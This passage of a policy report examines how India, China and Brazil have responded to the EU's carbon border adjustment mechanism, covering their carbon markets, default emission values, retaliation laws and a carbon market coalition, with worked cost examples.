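The scheme is intensity-based, so it limits emissions per tonne of product but not total emissions. The government gives each plant a target, and verifiers check its emissions after the financial year ends. A plant that beat its target receives one free credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it saved, which it can sell on a power exchange or keep for later years. A plant that missed its target must buy credits to cover the difference.

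Suppose a steelworks makes a million tonnes of steel, emits 2.2 tonnes per tonne of steel and has a target of 2.15. It must buy 50,000 credits. A second works with the same output and target that emits only 2.10 tonnes per tonne would earn 50,000 credits, which it could sell to the first. If the second works doubled its output with the same emissions per tonne, it would earn 100,000 credits, even though its total emissions had doubled.

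At an assumed credit price of €10, the first steelworks would pay €500,000, or 50 cents per tonne of steel. A tax of €10 per tonne on all its emissions would cost €22 per tonne of steel. The incentive to make further cuts is the same either way, because each tonne of carbon dioxide the works avoids saves it €10. If credits do sell for €10, the scheme could change what firms do while costing them very little on average.

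The government plans to cover about 800 plants in nine sectors, but in February 2026 only about 490 had targets. *India kicks off carbon trading programme but key polluters left out* (Dinakar, 2026) reports that the government set targets in October 2025 for 281 plants making aluminium, cement, paper, and chlorine and caustic soda, and in January 2026 for 208 more in secondary aluminium, oil refining, petrochemicals and textiles. An adviser at the Environmental Defense Fund told Dinakar that these sectors would initially cover 20% of emissions. Power stations are outside the scheme.

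Steel and fertiliser, both subject to CBAM, still had no targets. The bureau's director, Saurabh Diddi, said in July that draft targets for steel were out for consultation, according to IANS's *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (2026).

The first targets cannot have had much effect on emissions in the year they covered, April 2025 to March 2026. The first group of plants learned its final targets halfway through that year, and the second group eleven weeks before it ended. The second year, which began in April 2026, will be a fairer test.

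### Trading dates, targets and penalties

The start of trading slipped during 2026. In February, Diddi expected the bureau to issue credits in October and firms to trade them between November and January. In July, he expected trading to begin by October. But on 15 November, *India's carbon credit market needs liquidity and credible price signals* (2026), a Business Standard column by Ajay Tyagi and Diya Shah, still described trading as yet to start. India's carbon market therefore had no market price nearly eleven months after importers became liable for CBAM.

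Tyagi and Shah expect the price to be low when it comes. The government bases each plant's target on its past emissions, so a dirty plant gets an easier target than a clean one in the same industry. If most plants can meet their targets easily, many will have credits to sell and few will need to buy them. Firms may also learn that cutting emissions now leads to a harder target later. The government sets targets for three years at a time, which only partly solves this problem.

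The penalty for missing a target also caps the price of credits. A firm that could pay a fine of €5 for each missing credit would not buy credits at €10. Keshari lists weak penalties and gaps in verification among the experts' main concerns.

A market can also fail for lack of traders. South Korea at first kept financial firms out of its carbon market, and according to Tyagi and Shah, trading stalled for eight months in 2015. Only 0.06% of the allowances changed hands in the first year. The government later admitted financial intermediaries and appointed state banks as market makers, which quote prices to both buyers and sellers. By 2021 yearly trading had risen almost tenfold, to 54.7 million tonnes. Tyagi and Shah want India to use market makers from the start and to allow futures trading, so that firms can fix the cost of meeting their targets in advance.

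### Recognition by the United Kingdom and the EU

The United Kingdom has put India's scheme on an indicative list of foreign carbon prices that qualify for relief from its border charge, which is due to start on 1 January 2027. British importers of Indian goods will be able to claim relief for a carbon price paid in India if they can document it. In a Hindustan Times opinion piece, Singh expects the benefit to be limited because the Indian price may be far below the British one and small exporters will struggle to provide verified data.

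The EU took longer to decide whether to recognise India's scheme. In July 2026 two Indian lawyers, Shukla and Shandilya (2026), warned in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices* that payments under the scheme might not count as a carbon price "effectively paid", which the EU requires for a deduction. The two sides were still discussing recognition in early October, according to ETV Bharat. The deduction rules that the Commission issued in November settled the formal question by including India among the countries whose schemes the EU recognises.

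The lawyers' doubt still applies to the amount. In the example, the steelworks that missed its target paid 50 cents per tonne of steel, so the deduction would reduce the EU bill for 2026 from €64.82 to €64.32 per tonne. The steelworks that beat its target paid nothing, so its customer would have nothing to deduct, although the steelworks' lower emissions would reduce the bill directly. A steelworks with no target would also earn no deduction.

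India could increase the deduction by setting much stricter targets, which would make plants pay for a larger share of their emissions. With a target of 1.1 tonnes, the steelworks in the example would have to buy credits for half its emissions, at a cost of €11 per tonne of steel. But it would pay this on all its output, and the average Indian steelmaker sells most of its steel at home, so the industry would be worse off.

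### Why India set up the scheme

The clearest evidence that CBAM influenced the scheme comes from an unnamed senior official, who told Dinakar that the government had "hastened" its adoption as a counter to CBAM. The government has also been asking the EU and the United Kingdom to recognise the scheme, and by July 2026 Diddi was presenting it to exporters as a way to reduce their compliance costs.

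Khaitan & Co's *Carbon Credits Enter The Market* (2026) traces India's carbon market to the Energy Conservation Act of 2001, which laid the groundwork for regulating energy efficiency. A 2022 amendment gave the government power to create the market. The same year, India updated its Paris Agreement pledge, promising to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 45% from 2005 levels by 2030. Targets based on emissions per tonne of product suit that promise well.

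These dates show that India was adapting a system of energy regulation it already had. The word "hastened" also implies that the government would eventually have set up a carbon market without CBAM. The EU could still have influenced India's decision, because the Commission proposed CBAM in July 2021, before the amendment.

The government publicly explains the scheme as climate policy. When India presented it at the WTO in June 2026, the commerce ministry described it in terms of the country's pledges under the Paris Agreement and the principle of differentiated responsibilities, according to IANS's *India showcases carbon credit trading scheme at WTO Trade and Environment Week* (2026). This is weak evidence of the government's motives, because India calls CBAM unjustifiable discrimination and would be unlikely to tell the WTO that the charge had persuaded it to price carbon.

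CBAM seems to have affected the timing of India's carbon market more than its design. The government began by setting targets for several industries that the EU does not charge, including paper and textiles, and left steel until later. Steel makes up 90% of the affected exports, so it should have come first if the scheme had been designed mainly to reduce India's CBAM bill. Steel may have been technically harder to include, or its producers may have resisted a cost on all their output in return for a small saving in Europe.

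## China: protest and a wider emissions trading system

China objected to a carbon border charge before the EU had proposed one, but had not retaliated as of early December 2026. It has extended its own carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, three of the industries the charge covers. The EU buys so little of China's steel that the charge gives the government only a weak reason to retaliate or to extend its carbon market.

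### A large exporter with a small stake

The charge covered only 3.5% of China's exports to the EU when it began, according to Caixin Global's *Five things to know about how China is bracing* (2026). Most of the affected trade is steel. China sold the EU nearly 2 million tonnes of finished steel in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *China threatens EU after carbon border tax takes effect* (2026), citing the European Steel Association. That was about 7% of the EU's steel imports, which Mysteel's *A glimpse into CBAM's impact on Chinese steel export costs* (2026) puts at 27.4 million tonnes. But China made about a billion tonnes of crude steel that year, so the EU took roughly 0.2% of its output.

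China's exposure looks larger by value. SteelRadar puts Chinese exports of steel goods under CBAM at about $14.6 billion in 2022, or 8% of the sector's total. Finished steel alone can't explain this figure, because 2 million tonnes would then have cost more than $7,000 a tonne. The total probably includes a lot of screws, pipes and steel structures, which CBAM already covers.

SteelRadar puts China's aluminium exports to the EU at $5.5 billion, or 14% of its total aluminium exports. In 2022, China smelted about 40 million tonnes of aluminium and exported about 6.6 million. If the EU's share was similar by weight, it bought around 2% of China's output. ACER, the EU's energy regulators' agency, publishes an index of trade exposure to CBAM called *CHEST APPLICATION*. China scores 0.44% for aluminium, compared with 3.33% for Kazakhstan and 6.46% for Mozambique.

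The largest producers seem fairly relaxed. Ge Qing of China's nonferrous metals association said the effect on big aluminium companies such as Chinalco was "not significant", as quoted in UDN's *歐盟碳邊境稅CBAM上路 陸商務部稱「具貿易保護色彩」堅決反對* (2026). These companies export fairly little and can trace their own production data, which show emissions far below the EU's default values.

China has much more to lose from the planned 2028 extension to downstream products. The extension would cover machinery, car parts and household appliances, which China sells to Europe in large quantities. The chamber of commerce for machinery and electronics exporters sees "substantial overlap" with its members' products, according to Global Times' *China seeks public feedback on EU's CBAM, proposed expansion*. The extension would also affect steelmakers, because they supply the factories that make those goods.

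### From Xi Jinping's warning to the January statement

In April 2021, three months before the Commission proposed CBAM, Xi Jinping told Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel in a video call that climate change should not become an excuse for trade barriers. Chinese officials have kept to that position, usually while offering to talk. S&P Global's *China relaxes carbon policies on steel, aluminum sectors amid tariff dispute* (2025) reports that Liu Zhenmin, the climate envoy, repeated China's firm opposition in April 2025 and called for further negotiations with the EU.

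The commerce ministry made more specific objections on 1 January 2026, the day importers became liable for the charge. In a statement carried by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), a spokesperson said the EU had set "significantly higher" default values for Chinese goods and planned to raise them every year for three years. The ministry called this unfair and discriminatory. It suspected a breach of WTO rules on most-favoured-nation and national treatment, and invoked the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

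The ministry also objected to the downstream extension, saying it went beyond climate action. It accused the EU of a "double standard" for loosening its 2035 ban on new combustion-engine cars while tightening rules for foreigners, according to Xinhua's *China stresses climate cooperation with EU, vows measures against unfair trade rules*. The spokesperson said China would take "all necessary measures" against unfair trade restrictions but did not name any.

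The reference to default values made China's position easier to negotiate over, because the EU could lower a default value by amending a technical annex. Satisfying an objection to unilateral carbon charges would have required the EU to abandon CBAM.

### Talks without CBAM and a consultation in December

China and the EU set up a new series of trade talks in 2026. At the first meeting, on 29 June, they agreed on four subjects, according to China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026): the balance of trade and investment, export controls, intellectual property and WTO reform. The second meeting, in Beijing on 8 and 9 October, produced 16 points of agreement, all reproduced in HK01's *中歐貿易投資磋商 聯合聲明列16點共識 就混能車貿易達成諒解*. They deal with hybrid cars, rare earths, medical devices, cosmetics and a cattle disease, but none mentions CBAM.

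The published list does not show whether China raised the charge without success or did not raise it at all. China agreed to keep facilitating export licences for rare earths but obtained nothing on CBAM in the published text.

Officials have discussed the charge at a more technical level. In April 2026 the China Iron and Steel Association brought together more than 140 participants, including the largest steelmakers. Environment ministry officials told them that talks with the EU were continuing on whether it would recognise Chinese emission factors, according to SteelOrbis' *Çinli üreticiler SKDM’nin çelik ihracatı üzerindeki etkilerini masaya yatırdı*. These factors convert a quantity of fuel or material into emissions. The association promised to send the industry's proposals to the government and help companies comply.

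On 1 December 2026, the day the EU institutions reached their provisional deal on downstream products, China's commerce ministry opened a public consultation on CBAM. Companies have until 31 December to describe lost sales, higher costs and difficulties in complying. The consultation also covers whether the charge breaks agreements between China and the EU and how the ministry could respond, according to SteelOrbis' *China launches public consultation on impact of EU CBAM and downstream extension* (2026). The ministry had not set out any retaliation at that point, according to EFE's *China sondeará a sus exportadores sobre el impacto del 'arancel al carbono'* (2026).

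The consultation is not a formal trade-barrier investigation, but the answers could support one. Such an investigation might follow the course of China's earlier complaint about the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. The ministry opened that investigation in 2024 at the request of the same machinery and electronics chamber, and found in January 2025 that the EU's practices were trade barriers. In October 2026 the two sides agreed to a technical dialogue on those rules, according to HK01.

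China has gone further in other disputes with the EU. It held up Airbus orders in the airline dispute, and it opened trade cases against European brandy, pork and dairy products after the EU began investigating subsidies for Chinese electric cars. The car dispute involved one of China's most important growth industries, while CBAM has so far mostly affected a small share of its steel. If the downstream extension becomes law, the government will have a stronger reason to retaliate.

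### The default value for a tonne of slab

Until the end of 2025, importers without plant data could use default values based on global averages. For 2026 the Commission switched to country averages plus a mark-up, which put the default values for Chinese goods among the highest in the world, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian, cited by UDN. For steel, the mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028.

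The consultancy Fastmarkets estimated that the default values would add about €144 to the cost of a tonne of Chinese steel slab, the thick semi-finished block that mills roll into sheet (Caixin Global). Under the CBAM formula, that implies a default value of roughly 3.26 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of slab. At a certificate price of €75, €144 pays for 1.92 tonnes, and the EU deducts the other 1.336 tonnes for free allocation, as in the earlier steel example. The 10% mark-up accounts for about 0.30 tonnes of the default value, or €22.

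| One tonne of Chinese slab in 2026, certificates at €75 | Emissions counted | EU bill |
|---|---|---|
| Default value with mark-up | 3.26 tonnes | €144 |
| Same value without the mark-up | 2.96 tonnes | €122 |
| Verified plant data, assuming 2.2 tonnes | 2.20 tonnes | €65 |

The country average itself accounts for most of the difference between the default bill and the bill for a mill with verified emissions of 2.2 tonnes. This explains why the ministry attacked the "baseline" values as well as the planned increases. Those increases would raise the mark-up from 10% to 30% by 2028, adding about another €44 per tonne.

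Two analysts, one at the Beijing think tank iGDP and the other at the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, agree that the EU's figure for Chinese steel is far above actual emissions. *欧盟碳边境调节机制(CBAM)政策进展与前瞻* (刘 and 秦, 2026) points out that the Commission's final values no longer match its own research centre's 2023 estimates, which the Commission had used in an earlier draft.

European importers have complained about the default values too. In S&P Global's *European steel sector reels from carbon border tax hit* (2026), the president of the steel distributors' association Eurometal calls the system "a mystery" and suggests that the Commission rushed to meet a deadline. According to SteelOrbis' *Gerber Steel warns EU of serious errors in CBAM default values* (2026), a German distributor found that some values were higher for semi-finished products than for more processed goods, even though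 further processing adds emissions. The distributor's detailed examples concern stainless steel from Taiwan, so they show errors in the data but not necessarily in the Chinese figures.

The EU's best answer is that a mill can avoid the default value by supplying verified data. This is reasonable for Baowu, the giant state-owned steelmaker, but less so for a small factory that buys steel from several mills and would have to trace the emissions of each. Even large mills had difficulty in 2026, because verifiers could not join the EU's registry until September. Importers therefore had to agree prices without knowing which emissions figure they could eventually use.

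A single default value for all countries would address the complaint of discrimination but would not necessarily reduce the cost. The United Kingdom will use a single value for each steel product, whatever its origin, in 2027 and 2028. SteelOrbis' *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values* (2026) lists 3.571 tonnes for a type of slab, including a 10% mark-up. The British and EU methods may differ, but this figure is higher than the value implied by Fastmarkets' estimate for China. Chinese exporters would probably gain more from cheap and quick verification than from equal treatment.

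### How the national carbon market works

China opened its national ETS on 16 July 2021, two days after the Commission proposed CBAM. At first it covered only power generation. In March 2025 the environment ministry added steel, cement and aluminium smelting, starting with their emissions from 2024. According to the ministry, the market covered 3,378 companies in 2025, of which 2,087 generated power, 962 made cement, 232 made steel and 97 smelted aluminium.

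China's carbon market covers more emissions than any other. It now covers about 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, over 65% of the country's emissions, vice environment minister Li Gao said in October 2026 (Global Times, *China’s cumulative carbon emission trading volume exceeds 1 billion tonnes*, 2026).

China's emissions trading system, like India's, is intensity-based. The government multiplies a plant's output by a target for emissions per tonne of product and gives the plant that many allowances for free. If a mill makes a million tonnes of steel with a target of 2.134 tonnes of emissions per tonne, it receives 2.134 million allowances. If it emits 2.2 million tonnes, it must buy 66,000 more, equal to 3% of its emissions.

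The government eased the new industries into the system. For 2024, it gave each plant enough allowances to cover its emissions, so no plant had to buy any. Intensity targets began with 2025 emissions.

Companies trade few allowances. In 2025 they traded 235 million tonnes, according to the environment ministry, which is less than 3% of the emissions the market covers. The average price that year was 62.36 yuan per tonne, and the year-end price was 74.63 yuan. By 20 October 2026 the price had reached 98.11 yuan, more than double its level at the launch, according to 최, in *中 탄소배출권 거래량 10억t 돌파, 2027년 유화분야로 확대*. That price is roughly €12 at about 8.2 yuan to the euro, or about a sixth of the EU price.

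The ministry says more than 1,100 companies earned about 36 billion yuan through the market by cutting emissions between 2021 and 2025. These earnings are weak evidence that the market reduced emissions, because a plant with an easy target can earn money from surplus allowances without changing anything. The price rise is somewhat better evidence that allowances have become scarcer.

China's next step is to cap total emissions. At present, a plant's free allowances grow with its output. Under a cap, the government would fix the total number of allowances in advance, so growth at one plant would leave fewer for the others. In August 2025, the Communist Party leadership and the government said they would introduce caps in industries with fairly stable emissions by 2027 and largely complete a cap-based market by 2030.

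Li's ministry confirmed the plan in October 2026. 최 reports that the ministry intends to add petrochemicals and chemicals by 2027, lower emissions per unit of product by about 3% in the industries covered, and gradually sell a larger share of allowances. The value of the EU deduction depends mainly on how large that share will be for steel, which it has not said.

### What a Chinese allowance takes off the EU bill

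In the earlier example, making a tonne of steel produces 2.2 tonnes of emissions. Allowances for those emissions would cost €26.40 at the traded price of €12. If an importer could deduct that amount, its EU bill for 2026 would fall from €64.82 to €38.42 per tonne of steel. But the EU deducts only what the producer has effectively paid, and the Chinese government gives out nearly all allowances for free.

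A steel mill that is 3% short of allowances buys 0.066 allowances for each tonne of steel, which costs it €0.79. Averaged over all its emissions, this cost is €0.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide, although allowances trade at €12 per tonne.

| Share of allowances the mill must buy | Paid in China per tonne of steel | EU bill after the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €64.82 |
| 3% | €0.79 | €64.03 |
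| 20% | €5.28 | €59.54 |
| 100% | €26.40 | €38.42 |

The average for the whole industry may be lower still. If the steel industry's allowances roughly match its emissions, the dirtier mills' payments for extra allowances go to the cleaner mills that sell them, and steelmakers as a group pay almost nothing. The default carbon price that the Commission may publish for China could therefore be close to zero, unless the Commission counts the purchases and ignores the sales.

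Liu and Qin expected the EU to reject Chinese carbon costs for the time being, because China's market had no absolute cap and sold few allowances. The November 2026 rules do recognise those costs, but they reduce the EU charge by very little.

### Did CBAM drive the extension?

The timing fits the claim that CBAM influenced the expansion of China's emissions trading system. China added steel, cement and aluminium less than two years after the EU adopted CBAM, which covers all three, and left paper, aviation and most chemicals for later. Chinese officials have also openly sought foreign recognition of the country's carbon market. At COP30 in November 2025, Li Gao named "international mutual recognition" among the market's lessons, according to Xinhua.

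刘 and 秦 link further reform to the EU's rules more directly. They urge the government to move faster to absolute caps and to raise the share of paid allowances in stages, in view of what the EU counts as a carbon price. They hope this will spare steelmakers from paying for the same carbon twice. However, their advice comes from outside the government and concerns the next stage of the market, because the extension had already happened.

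China had planned a market for these industries long before the European Commission proposed the border charge. It announced regional trials in 2011. In a joint statement with Barack Obama in September 2015, almost six years before the Commission's proposal, Xi said China would start a national market in 2017, covering power, steel, chemicals, building materials, paper and nonferrous metals. That list included all three industries added in 2025, since cement is a building material and aluminium is a nonferrous metal. The market opened several years late and at first covered only power.

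A simpler explanation for the choice of industries is that steel and cement are China's largest industrial sources of carbon dioxide. Cement makers account for about three-quarters of the companies that joined the trading system in 2025, but China sells hardly any cement to the EU, which suggests that protecting exports was not the government's main aim.

The revenue argument doesn't explain much either. If China charged its steelmakers for 20% of their allowances, they would pay about €5.3 billion a year on a billion tonnes of steel, assuming each tonne of steel emits 2.2 tonnes of CO2. The deduction from the EU's charge on the 2 million tonnes sold there would be worth about €11 million. Including screws and pipes would make the deduction several times larger, and the downstream extension would add more, but it would still be tiny compared with what the steelmakers paid.

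The government has also put other concerns before carbon prices. In April 2025, a month after the government extended the carbon market, S&P Global reported that China was relaxing carbon policies for steel and aluminium producers, whose finances were strained during the tariff dispute with the United States.

CBAM therefore probably did not give China the idea of pricing carbon in these industries, but it may have helped to end the delay by giving the environment ministry an argument that the commerce ministry and exporters would take seriously. Unlike in India's case, no official statement confirms this. Whether China makes steelmakers buy their allowances would be a better test of the EU's influence, because they have the most to gain from free allocation and the deduction from the EU charge would make up for little of what they lost.

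### Carbon footprints and emissions data

China is also writing its own rules for measuring the emissions of individual products. In 2024 the environment ministry and other departments set a goal of about 100 standards for product carbon footprints by 2027 and about 200 by 2030. A general national standard took effect in October 2024. It closely follows ISO 14067, the international standard for product carbon footprints, so China started from a compatible method.

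But a carbon footprint normally covers more emissions than CBAM does. It includes those from mining the ore, transporting it and generating the electricity, and sometimes those from using and scrapping the product. For steel, CBAM counts only the direct emissions from the steelworks and from making certain materials it buys. A Chinese exporter may therefore have to produce a footprint under the national standard, an emissions report for the ETS and a separate calculation for its European customer, largely from the same fuel and production records.

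EU recognition of Chinese emission factors would reduce this duplication and could also change the charge. If an EU factor made a mill's emissions appear 5% higher than the Chinese one, the difference on a tonne of steel with emissions of 2.2 tonnes would be 0.11 tonnes, or €8.25 at a certificate price of €75. The EU has reason to be careful, since accepting factors that were too low would give Chinese mills an unearned discount. It also needs access to the underlying records, and Chinese steelmakers at the April meeting listed data security among their worries.

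刘 and 秦 recommend plant-level monitoring and product data that can satisfy the EU, along with easier lawful transfers of data abroad. They also call for green standards under China's own control and warn against following outside rules so closely that domestic industry suffers. These aims may conflict, but China could pursue both for some time by using measurements compatible with the EU's while keeping its own targets, benchmarks and labels.

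So far China's work abroad looks more like an effort to align standards with other countries than to promote a rival one. China leads the technical work of the carbon market coalition it founded with Brazil and the EU, whose tasks include developing common approaches to accounting and verification, according to Xinhua. To sponsor a rival standard, China would need to offer other countries' exporters easier access to its market in return for using its method, and it has not yet done so.

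## Brazil: a retaliation law, a carbon market law and a coalition with the EU

In less than a year, Brazil prepared to comply with European environmental rules, to retaliate against them and to help the EU spread carbon markets. President Lula signed a law creating a national emissions trading system in December 2024. In April 2025 he signed another that lets the government retaliate against foreign environmental rules, and in November his government launched a carbon market coalition whose first supporters included the EU and China. These policies conflict less than they seem to, because Brazil's farmers and steelmakers have very different interests in Europe.

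### What the reciprocity law allows

The retaliation law, Presidência da República's *Lei nº 15.122, de 11 de abril de 2025* (2025), applies when a foreign government uses trade pressure to change Brazil's policies, or when it breaks a trade agreement or takes away benefits that Brazil expected from one. It also applies when a foreign government unilaterally imposes environmental requirements that are more burdensome than Brazil's own.

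CBAM could well meet the environmental test. Brazil does not yet charge its steelmakers for carbon, so a European charge on their emissions is more burdensome than anything they face at home. When Brazilian officials apply the test, they must consider each side's capacities under the Paris Agreement and features of Brazil's economy such as its high share of renewable energy. The requirement to consider capacities brings something close to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities into Brazilian trade law.

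The government can respond by imposing duties on imported goods or services, or by suspending concessions it made in trade agreements. It can suspend intellectual property rights only if other measures would not work. The response should be proportionate to the harm as far as possible, and the law requires diplomatic consultations.

### A bill about farms and forests

Senator Zequinha Marinho's original 2023 bill was much cruder. It would have barred goods from countries that restricted trade on environmental grounds and had higher greenhouse gas emissions than Brazil, in effect answering the EU's border conditions with a Brazilian one. The bill, reprinted in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 3ª Reunião* (2025), did not specify whether it meant total emissions, emissions per person or emissions per tonne of product.

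Senator Tereza Cristina, who reported on the bill for the environment committee, warned that it would break the same WTO rules as the measures it was meant to punish. She asked the foreign ministry to help design a replacement that left room to negotiate. She cited the EU's deforestation law as an example of disguised protectionism. That law makes firms prove that goods such as soya and beef do not come from recently cleared land. She argued that Brazil needed its own law because the WTO could no longer settle appeals.

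According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Extraordinária, da Comissão de Meio Ambiente* (2025), Marinho told the committee that the law would give Brazil leverage to hold in reserve in climate negotiations. Senator Margareth Buzetti recalled that Brazil had protested against the deforestation law in 2023 but had no legal means of responding. Tereza Cristina said the power to retaliate in a different sector would make Brazil's threats credible. The choice of sector matters because a tariff on European machinery, for example, would also hurt the Brazilian factories that buy it.

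President Trump's tariffs then gave the bill momentum (MercoPress, *Lula enacts Reciprocity Law in reaction to Trump's tariffs*, 2025). Trench Rossi Watanabe's *Brazilian Economic Reciprocity Law is published to safeguard Brazilian interests* (2025) also mentions CBAM as part of the background. But the senators spoke mostly about farming and forests, and the deforestation law seems to have influenced them much more than the carbon charge did.

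### Threats over meat

The EU soon gave Brazil a reason to use the law, again over farming. On 3 September 2026 it stopped accepting Brazilian beef, poultry, eggs, honey and fish because it considered Brazil's controls on antimicrobial drugs in livestock inadequate. Correio Braziliense's *Brasil reage a veto da UE e ameaça reciprocidade no comércio* (2026) estimates that the ban could affect up to $2 billion of trade a year. Duarte's *Governo brasileiro poderá recorrer a medidas de reciprocidade contra UE* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the agriculture and foreign ministries reserved the right to take reciprocity measures if talks failed, without setting a deadline or naming any European product.

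On 13 August 2026, Brazil formally began to assess whether new American trade measures qualified for a response under its retaliation law. Trench Rossi Watanabe's *Brazil evaluates retaliation to U.S. trade measures* (2026) describes the procedure. Officials at Camex, the government's foreign trade chamber, have 30 days to report, and its executive committee has another 30 to decide whether the law applies. A proposed response goes to public consultation for up to 30 days, after which Camex's strategic council has 60 days to make the final decision.

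These steps add up to five months, or nine with every extension, plus the time needed to draft the proposal. The law also allows provisional measures in exceptional cases. The government can change or suspend any countermeasure at any time, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The long procedure gives the other side time to offer something, as Tereza Cristina wanted.

### The rebalancing mechanism in the EU–Mercosur agreement

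The trade agreement between the EU and Mercosur, the South American bloc that includes Brazil, may give Brazil another remedy. The two sides signed it on 17 January 2026. They have applied its trade part provisionally since 1 May, according to the European Commission's *EU-Mercosur Partnership Agreement and interim Trade Agreement*. The full agreement will replace that part once all parties have ratified it.

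Under the rebalancing mechanism, either side can complain that a measure "nullifies or substantially impairs" a benefit it expected from the agreement, even if the measure breaks no rule. The clause, which appears in an analysis by the French think tank Veblen Institute (2025), resembles the non-violation clause that Indian officials said they had obtained from the EU.

Only governments can bring a claim, so Brazil's farm confederation, CNA, had to ask the Brazilian government to bring one over the meat ban. Under the agreement's dispute procedure, the two sides first consult and can then turn to an arbitration panel. CNA believes Brazil could seek equivalent compensation or withdraw a proportionate share of the tariff cuts it has given the EU.

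WTO law has long included a similar type of complaint. A government that loses such a case may keep its measure, but the two sides are supposed to agree on an adjustment to make up for the lost benefit. If arbitrators took the same approach here, Brazil could win a case over CBAM and get, say, a larger beef quota, while its steel exporters still faced the charge.

It is disputed whether the mechanism covers CBAM. Table.Media's *Mercosur* (2025) described its reach over CBAM as controversial, and reported that the Commission had accepted the mechanism in return for stronger environmental commitments from Mercosur. Three legal experts quoted in Agence Europe's *Rebalancing mechanism of EU/Mercosur agreement will apply to texts of ‘Green Deal’* think it covers EU environmental laws that were not yet fully in force. The Veblen Institute's *Analysis of the Rebalancing Mechanism of the EU MERCOSUR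 Free Trade Agreement* calls its use against CBAM "predictable", partly because it is hard to say when a law that takes effect in stages is fully in force.

The EU can reply that Brazil knew about CBAM when it signed the agreement. The EU had adopted the CBAM regulation in 2023, and importers became liable 16 days before the signing. The EU also charged no ordinary customs duty on most steel before the agreement, so Brazilian steelmakers gained little from the agreement that CBAM could take away. Brazil would have a better case over the planned extension of CBAM to downstream products. The Commission proposed the extension in December 2025, after the two sides had negotiated the mechanism but before they signed, and some of those products do face EU tariffs.

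The Commission has already used a similar defence over meat. Its trade spokesman, Olof Gill, says in Veja's *UE insiste que embargo à carne brasileira é ‘proporcional’* that exporters had long known about the antibiotic rules and had enough time to adapt. If Brazil brought a claim over meat, the panel would probably have to decide how much advance notice counts, and that decision would help predict the outcome of a claim against CBAM.

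Environmental campaigners worry that the threat of a claim will be enough to weaken EU rules. CAN Europe quotes a Latin American campaigner who says the Mercosur countries pushed for the mechanism. She thinks the deforestation legislation is among the laws most at risk.

### The emissions trading law

Brazil's emissions trading law, Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 15.042, de 11 de dezembro de 2024* (2024), provides for a limit on the total emissions of the plants it covers. In that respect it is closer to the EU's carbon market than India's and China's intensity-based schemes are. Firms that emit more than 10,000 tonnes a year have to monitor and report their emissions, and those above 25,000 tonnes have further duties, according to a summary by Carrilho. The main one is to hold allowances. At 2.2 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel, a steelworks passes the higher threshold when it makes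 about 11,400 tonnes a year, so the law would cover any sizeable coal-based steelworks.

The carbon market law leaves out primary agricultural production, although farming and deforestation cause most of Brazil's emissions. The exclusion does not affect the country's CBAM bill, because the EU charge does not cover food. Farmers did well in congress, which spared them a carbon price and four months later passed a law to defend their exports.

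According to Brasil de Fato, the government has up to two years to write the regulations, and firms then have a year to install measuring systems. For two more years, firms will only have to monitor and report their emissions. If each stage takes the full time, Brazil will issue its first allowances around the end of 2029. The law provides for free allocation during the first allocation period, and the system will fully operate only after that.

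By 2030, the importer of the tonne of steel in the earlier examples would owe the EU about €112, because current EU law would reduce free allocation to 51.5% of its original level. Brazil's finance ministry could keep some of that money only by selling allowances, because allowances given out for free earn no deduction from the EU charge.

Brazil's plans for a carbon market predate CBAM. A 2009 climate law provided for one, and *Parecer de Plenário, sobre o Projeto de Lei nº 182, de 2024* (Barros, 2024) records that the bill that became the 2024 law had a lower-house number dating from 2015. The bill's contents changed a good deal before it passed. Advisers to business now link the two policies. The law firm Demarest urged exporters to respond to a consultation on Brazil's answer to CBAM and tied that answer to the new trading system. Rafael Della Barba of the consultancy WayCarbon argues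 in DatamarNews' *CBAM reshapes Brazilian steel and aluminum exports to Europe* that Brazil needs to get its market working because rival exporters have moved ahead. These comments came after the law passed, so they are better evidence of how industry hopes to use it than of why congress adopted it.

### The Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets

Brazil launched the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets on 7 November 2025, at the leaders' summit before COP30. A compliance market is one that firms must join by law, unlike the voluntary trade in carbon credits. Eleven parties supported the declaration on the first day, including Brazil, China, the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and Mexico, according to Marques on the COP30 website. Neither India nor South Africa is among the first twelve supporters listed in SteelOrbis' *EU joins Brazil’s initiative to promote global development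 of compliance carbon markets*. ICAP reported that 17 countries and the EU had backed the declaration by 15 November.

Members take on few obligations. They agree to exchange experience on carbon pricing, emissions accounting, verification and the use of carbon credits. According to the Salata Institute's *Harvard-MIT research shapes COP30 initiative on carbon market integration*, the declaration says the coalition "will explore options to promote interoperability" of members' markets "in the long term". This falls far short of the full linking that would exempt a country from CBAM.

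The coalition became a formal body in 2026, when Brazil, China and the Commission signed its founding document in Florence (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU, Brazil and China launch coalition to boost integrity and effectiveness*). It is open to countries with a nationwide compliance carbon market. Brazil chairs it for the first two years, with China and the Commission as co-chairs, and Germany and New Zealand were the first other members (ChemXplore's *EU, Brazil and China launch Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets*). Brazil holds the chair although its own carbon market will not begin trading for several years.

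ICAP reported that coalition members were to set up a secretariat and adopt a work plan at a conference in Wuhan on 15 September 2026. The technical work matters most for exporters because the coalition, unlike the BRICS partnership, includes the EU, which decides whose emissions figures it accepts for CBAM.

The EU has also been trying to spread carbon pricing by other means. SteelOrbis notes that the Commission created a task force in April 2024 to help partner countries build carbon markets. The coalition lets the EU pursue the same aim in a group that a developing country proposed and chairs, which makes the policy harder to dismiss as a European imposition. In return, China and Brazil get a say in the technical standards without having to drop their objections to CBAM.

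### A forum outside the negotiations

On the same day in November 2025, Lula launched the Integrated Forum on Climate Change and Trade. Brazil's foreign ministry describes it as "independently placed between the climate and trade regimes" in *Launch of the Integrated Forum on Climate Change and Trade (IFCCT)*. Governments can discuss trade measures there but do not negotiate, according to Down To Earth's *COP30 launches forum to navigate climate and trade tensions*.

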